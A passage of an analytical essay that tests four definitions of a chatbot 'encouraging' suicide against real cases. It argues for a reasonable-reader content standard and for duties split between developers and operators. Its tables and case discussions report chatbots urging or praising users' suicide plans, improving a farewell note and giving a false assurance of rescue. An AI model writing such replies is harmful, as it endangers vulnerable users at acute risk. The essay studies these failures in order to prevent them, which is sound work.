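A randomised trial could distinguish between these explanations by giving similar people different replies and following them up. But no ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal people to a chatbot that encourages them, and existing trials of therapy chatbots tend to exclude people at high risk. Suicide is also too rare for a small trial to reliably detect a difference in deaths. Suppose 2% of a high-risk group would die by suicide within a year, and a worse style of reply raised that to 2.2%. By a standard rule of thumb, researchers would need about 80,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

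Researchers could answer smaller questions, such as which of two replies that clinicians consider safe leads more people to talk to someone they know. One reply could suggest a helpline, and the other could help the user choose a friend and decide what to say. If 18% of people would talk to someone they know after the first reply, and the second doubled the odds, about 190 people in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference.

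## Definitions of active encouragement, tested on the cases

People use the word "encourage" in at least four ways, so even a perfect trial of chatbot replies would not show which ones encouraged suicide.

- By intention: someone encourages suicide by saying something in order to make another person end their life, or be more willing to.
- By content: words encourage suicide if a reasonable reader who knew the conversation would take them as urging the person to end their life or approving of it.
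- By effect: words encourage suicide if they make it more likely that the person will end their life.
- By role: words encourage suicide if they contribute to the person's plan, for example by supplying help or resolve.

English and Californian criminal law require intention. The Minnesota Supreme Court used a dictionary definition of "encourage", to give courage, confidence or hope, which is closest to the effect definition. The red flags in the Singapore study of simulated users mostly concern content. Zhang and colleagues sorted Replika's harmful replies by the role the chatbot played.

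### Urging and persuading

J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts helps explain why these definitions give different answers. In *How to Do Things with Words*, he imagines a man who says "Shoot her!" In saying this, the man urges his listener to shoot, and by saying it he may or may not persuade them. Austin called urging an illocutionary act and persuading a perlocutionary one. He offered a rough test for telling them apart: a speaker can say "I warn you that" or "I argue that", but not "I convince you that". We can tell whether someone argued for a conclusion without knowing whether anybody believed it.

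"Encourage" can mean urging someone or giving them courage. The content definition follows the first sense and the effect definition follows the second.

A reply can even have the opposite effect from what its words suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) gives the example of a warning that the ice is thin, which may encourage someone to take the risk. Similarly, a helpline number might leave a user feeling dismissed and closer to suicide, though no reader would take the number as approval of suicide.

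Philosophers disagree about whether urging requires an intention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin (1911—1960)* describes a long dispute between conventionalists and intentionalists. Conventionalists hold that words count as urging because of a language's shared conventions, and Austin himself called illocutionary acts, such as urging, conventional. Intentionalists hold that it depends on what the speaker means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* notes that someone who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep has promised nothing. If a chatbot has no intentions, an intentionalist can say that it is like the sleeper and never urges anyone to do anything.

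Voinea and colleagues note that, on most theories of meaning, a chatbot's output is strictly meaningless, though users can treat it as meaningful within a game of make-believe. The content definition applies either way, because it depends only on how a reader would take the words. If a fault changed a hospital's recorded phone message so that callers heard an instruction to end their lives, nobody would have urged anything, but the hospital would have to correct the message because of its content.

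### Encouragement as complicity

The role definition comes from theories of complicity. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The contribution must be at least potentially causal. People who commit a wrong jointly are more than complicit, and someone who merely overlooks a wrong may be less than complicit.

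Legal philosophers disagree about what effect encouragement must have to make someone complicit. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, thinks that someone who eggs on a kidnapper who was going ahead anyway is complicit only if the words actually encouraged the kidnapper. If they had no effect, they were a failed attempt to encourage him, which may still be wrong. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, thinks it is enough that the words could have made a difference, and compares them to a spare set of tools that a burglar takes along and never needs. According to Dyson (2022), in *The Contribution of Complicity*, English law requires that encouragement contribute significantly to the crime, but not that the crime depend on it.

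In Zane Shamblin's case, OpenAI could say that he would have died even without ChatGPT's praise. On Gardner's view, the praise still encouraged him if it strengthened his resolve. On Kutz's view, his family would not even have to show that it did.

The role definition has two serious problems, however. One is that it is too broad. Kutz observes that virtually anything a person says or does can help or encourage someone else, so the law relies on the accomplice's state of mind to limit liability. If a chatbot has no state of mind, that limit disappears. If a person planning suicide asks a chatbot for help finding their dog a new home, the chatbot contributes to the plan by answering, even if it knows nothing about the plan. Lepora and Goodin's scheme includes such contributors, whom the summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* describes as causal but not responsible. But it would be odd to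 say that the chatbot encouraged suicide by helping to find the dog a home.

The other problem is that complicity requires a principal, someone who commits the main wrong. In a suicide, that would be the person who died, and the encourager would be only a secondary wrongdoer. Adam Raine's parents complain about what ChatGPT did to their son, not about its part in a wrong he committed. Kaiserman (2021) argues in *Against Accomplice Liability* for abandoning the doctrine altogether. We can keep it and still think that a duty not to encourage suicide is owed directly to the person at risk.

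### Eight replies to one message

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have decided to end their life. The table shows whether each of eight replies would count as encouragement. Since a program may have no intentions, the intention column assumes a person wrote the reply.

| Reply | Intention | Content | Effect | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urging: tells the user to go ahead | Yes, unless joking or acting | Yes | Probably | Yes |
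| Praise: calls the user strong for deciding | Not always | Yes | Probably | Yes, if it adds resolve |
| Agreement: says the decision makes sense | Not always | Yes | Probably | Yes, if it adds resolve |
| Help with a note: drafts a farewell letter | Rarely | Usually | Unknown | Yes |
| Silent listening: keeps the user company and gives no view | No | No, unless it comes to look like acceptance | Depends on the comparison | Only if failing to object counts |
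| Refusal: declines to discuss the subject | No | No | Possibly | No |
| Referral: gives a helpline number and nothing else | No | No | Possibly, for some users | No |
| Dissuasion: asks the user to wait and tries to involve someone | No | No | Rarely | No |

The definitions largely agree about urging and dissuasion. They disagree about praise and agreement because people often comfort someone in despair by taking their side. A person who calls the user strong may only want to comfort them, but the user still hears that the decision to die was a good one. Whether agreement counts as encouragement also depends on what the reply agrees with. "That sounds unbearable" accepts the user's account of their pain, whereas saying that the decision makes sense accepts the act.

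If a chatbot drafts a farewell letter, most readers would take that as at least accepting the suicide, because the letter treats the death as settled. The chatbot could instead offer to write a letter that tells the family how bad things are and asks for their help.

Whether listening counts as encouragement under the effect definition depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of dying that night if nobody replies, 4% if the chatbot listens, and 3% if it asks good questions, which is the best reply. Listening lowers the risk by a fifth compared with no reply, but raises it by a third compared with asking good questions. If the comparison is always with the best possible reply, a chatbot encourages suicide whenever it gives a worse one, which is not how people use the word "encourage".

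Warren Quinn's account of doing and allowing harm, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes praise from listening by the contribution that most directly explains the harm. That contribution is something the chatbot wrote if its praise helps to explain a death, but something it left unsaid if it only listened. Fiona Woollard would reach a similar result by asking which facts are substantial, meaning suited by their nature to be part of a sequence that leads to harm. The chatbot's praise for the decision seems to be such a fact, whereas its failure to object is normally only a condition that let the sequence continue.

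Intending a death is different from encouraging it. Someone who lets a child drown in order to inherit a fortune intends the death but only allows it. The same is true of a malicious listener who says nothing, hoping the user will die. That listener may be a worse person than a friend who foolishly calls the decision brave, but only the friend has encouraged suicide.

Silence can still be wrong. Donohue (2024), in *Silence as complicity and action as silence*, argues that people have duties concerning one another's moral deliberation. Someone who knows that a colleague is harassing students and says nothing can therefore be complicit without causing or intending the harassment. Donohue cites Sanford Goldberg's view that others may take a person's silence after an assertion to mean that the person does not object to it. Similarly, a user who tells a chatbot that they have decided on suicide,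 and receives only warm companionship, could reasonably assume that the chatbot does not object.

Failing to object to a suicide plan is weaker than approving of it. A chatbot that has said in one plain sentence that the user should not kill themselves can then listen for hours without seeming to accept the plan.

### The cases under the four definitions

The next table has the same columns, but the intention column concerns the actual speaker. Many of the details about ChatGPT are allegations that no court has tested.

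| Words | Intention | Content | Effect | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michelle Carter telling Conrad Roy to go back | Apparently | Yes | Yes, the court found | Yes |
| William Melchert-Dinkel pressing a plan on Nadia Kajouji | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Doubtful, since she did not adopt it |
| Eliza asking Pierre why he had waited | None shown | Yes | Disputed | Yes, if it added resolve |
| Nomi's messages to Al Nowatzki | None shown | Yes | No | No, since he had no real plan |
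| "please do my sweet king", to Sewell Setzer | None shown | Yes, given the earlier chats | Unknown | Yes, if it added resolve |
| ChatGPT assessing Adam Raine's preparations | None shown | Yes, where it approves | Probably | Yes |
| ChatGPT telling Zane Shamblin he was ready | None shown | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| ChatGPT's philosophy lessons for Mathias Habib before 30 March | None shown | Only as a series, if at all | Unknown | No known plan |
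| Harry improving Sophie Rottenberg's note | None shown | Probably | Unknown | Yes |
| ChatGPT's assurance to Joshua Enneking | None shown | No | Yes, if he relied on it | Yes, if it replaced other help |

Only Carter's instruction plausibly counts as encouragement under all four definitions. The choice of definition matters a great deal for chatbots, but little when a person urges someone to die, means it and succeeds.

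The intention definition excludes every chatbot in the table. This is perverse because a company that employed people to write to lonely customers could then escape the charge of encouraging suicide by replacing those employees with a program that sent the same messages.

The effect definition counts a message as encouragement only if it raises someone's actual risk of suicide. This excludes the messages to Nowatzki, who was never in danger. Company tests could also never find encouragement under this definition, because companies test their chatbots with invented users or with staff who are not suicidal.

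A defender of the effect definition could say that a message encourages suicide if messages of that kind tend to raise the risk, whoever receives them, which would include Nowatzki's messages. But researchers can't run the trial that would show which kinds of message do this, so in practice people would have to judge by the words, as they would under the content definition.

Under the effect definition, the false assurance given to Enneking also counts as encouragement if he relied on it. The assurance was wrong because it was false and someone's safety might have depended on it. Calling it encouragement obscures why it was wrong and suggests the wrong remedy, since a filter for approving language would not catch it.

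The role definition has a similar fault, because it treats technical help and approval as one thing when a company needs different safeguards for each. A company can train a model to withhold practical information, but that safeguard doesn't cover much of what ChatGPT wrote to Shamblin, which contained no such information. Treating technical help separately does not excuse it. OpenAI says that Raine had already found such information elsewhere. Gardner discusses a similar defence, the arms dealer's claim that somebody else would have sold the weapons. He finds it lame because the dealer must justify his own sales, and he didn't make them to prevent anyone else's.

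The content definition fits most people's judgments best. It covers the messages to Nowatzki and Shamblin and excludes listening, refusal and referral. It also excludes a neutral answer to a technical question and a false promise of rescue, so the company needs separate duties to cover those. The definition is hardest to apply to the Setzer and Habib cases, where the meaning of a reply depends on months of conversation.

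### A working definition

The content definition needs additions to deal with such cases. Under a better version, a chatbot actively encourages suicide if a reasonable reader of the conversation would take its words as urging the user to end their life, approving of it, offering a reason for it, or dismissing the user's reasons for staying alive.

The last part comes from Woollard's point about barriers that belong to the victim. ChatGPT's answer about Shamblin's brother's graduation took away something that might have held Shamblin back, though it neither urged him to die nor praised him. A counsellor may also question a person's reason for living, for instance if someone says they are staying alive only out of fear of punishment. But the counsellor is looking for a better reason, and a reader of the conversation would see that.

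Stating a fact does not count as "offering a reason" just because a user might treat it as one. If a patient asks whether a disease is curable, an honest "no" may deepen their despair, but a reader would not take it as an argument for suicide.

The reader has to know the context, because the same words can do different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Questions can also imply things. Austin notes that you can convince a man that a woman is an adulteress just by asking whether it wasn't her handkerchief in someone's bedroom. Eliza's question about why Pierre had not acted sooner works the same way.

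Fiction is part of the context. Austin treated jokes, acting and poetry as uses of language in which the speaker isn't seriously trying to make anyone do anything. He wrote that Walt Whitman does not seriously incite the eagle of liberty to soar. Likewise, a chatbot that writes a character's speech for a novelist's draft isn't urging anyone to die, at least until the user says the story is about them.

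The reader should know what the user told the product in earlier chats, even if the model no longer had access to it. The definition settles only whether the reply was encouragement, so a company whose model had lost the earlier messages can still dispute blame. It is better to keep the two questions separate because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of killing and letting die, if one is worse by definition, the question of whether it is worse becomes trivial.

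Reviewers should not know what happened to the user afterwards. Someone who knows that Setzer died within minutes will find "please do" far more sinister than someone who reads it as part of a romantic conversation. Reviewers should therefore see each conversation only up to the reply in question, mixed with conversations from people who came to no harm.

A reasonable reader should account for the user's vulnerability by asking how the chatbot's words would strike a person in the state the user has described, whether that is a drunk 23-year-old or a lonely 15-year-old. Private meanings that the user gives to words count only if the user has mentioned them. When a user seems to be in danger and an ambiguous reply could plausibly be read as approving of suicide, the chatbot should choose clearer words or ask what the user means.

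A series of replies can express approval of suicide even if no single reply does, so reviewers should read the replies together. Habib's philosophy lessons would count as encouragement only if the log contains such a series.

Lepora and Goodin grade complicity by how proximate, reversible and frequent a contribution is, and these measures work equally well for encouragement. Approval an hour before an attempt is worse than the same words a year earlier, and fifty approving replies are worse than one.

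Reversibility is the most useful of the three for designers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people can take back a claim or a promise but not a punch. Approval of suicide is somewhere in between, because a chatbot can withdraw it, but any courage the approval has already given the user may remain. The withdrawal works only if the user is still there to read it, and it must say that the earlier reply was wrong and that the user should not act on it. A model that detects its own bad reply should say this at once, before it offers a helpline number.

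### Who can prevent such replies

This definition implies a duty to take reasonable care that the chatbot does not write such things. If a program isn't a moral agent, it cannot have that duty, and a user in crisis shouldn't have to supervise the chatbot.

When the developer and the operator are different firms, neither can prevent a chatbot from encouraging suicide alone. The developer can train the model and test it in long conversations, but may never see the personality an operator has written or know a particular user's age. The operator may know both and hold the chat history, but usually can't retrain the model. So the developer should prevent operators from switching off the rule against encouragement. The operator should give the model whatever information it needs to recognise danger, and should also watch for failures and report them to the developer.

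A company may describe its part in a bad reply as merely failing to stop it. One of Quinn's examples, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that this is sometimes too lenient. A passenger on a train is hurrying to rescue people from drowning when he notices someone tied to the track ahead. He could stop the train but chooses not to. Quinn thinks the passenger kills that person, because the train acts as his agent by taking him where he wants to go.

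If a company knows its chatbot has been urging users to die, and leaves it running unchanged because it wants the conversations to continue, it is in a similar position to the passenger but has a much worse reason. If the company doesn't know, the comparison fails, and the company is at most careless.

### Whether the definition is too vague

Developers can train a language model to follow a standard based on what a reasonable reader would think, even if they can't program that standard directly. They can have people or other models grade thousands of replies, then train the model to produce more replies like the good ones. Researchers have already turned similar judgments into labels, and the grading model in *K-Bench* nearly always matched the clinicians' consensus.

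Removing bad examples from the training text would not be enough. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that a model can produce harmful text even if it never saw anything like it in training. The company therefore has to grade what the model writes.

A harder objection is that the graders disagree. The clinicians OpenAI consulted reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose each case has a right verdict, clinicians make mistakes independently, and they are equally likely to err in either direction. If they agree 74% of the time, each clinician is right about 85% of the time, and a majority vote of five clinicians would be right about 97% of the time.

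Real panels would do worse than this, because their members would find the same cases hard. But OpenAI asked its clinicians whether a whole response was desirable, which involves tone, length and the choice of advice. They would probably agree more often on the narrower question of whether a reply approves of suicide.

Courts already use standards of this kind. In negligence cases, judges ask what a reasonable person would have done, and they apply that test to surgeons and lorry drivers without a complete list of careless acts. Henderson and colleagues argue against both blanket immunity and broad liability for what AI systems write, and want courts to look closely at how a system works. A court could do that here by asking how the company graded its model's replies, how long its test conversations were, and what it did about the failures it found.

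Developers and courts don't need to use the same cut-off for what counts as encouragement. A developer could train its model to avoid any reply that even one reviewer in five reads as approval of suicide, since a clearer reply is nearly always available. If the model learned to refuse whenever it was unsure, it might refuse to discuss sad poems and gloomy philosophers, so the developer should train it to ask what the user means instead.

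A court deciding whether to blame a company should require much wider agreement about what a reply meant. Almost any panel would read "You're just ready" as approval when the user has said he means to die that night. A panel might disagree about "Please do my sweet king" even after reading the earlier chats. Character Technologies should still have trained its model not to send such a reply to a boy who had talked about suicide, but a court might reasonably hesitate to blame the company for that line alone.
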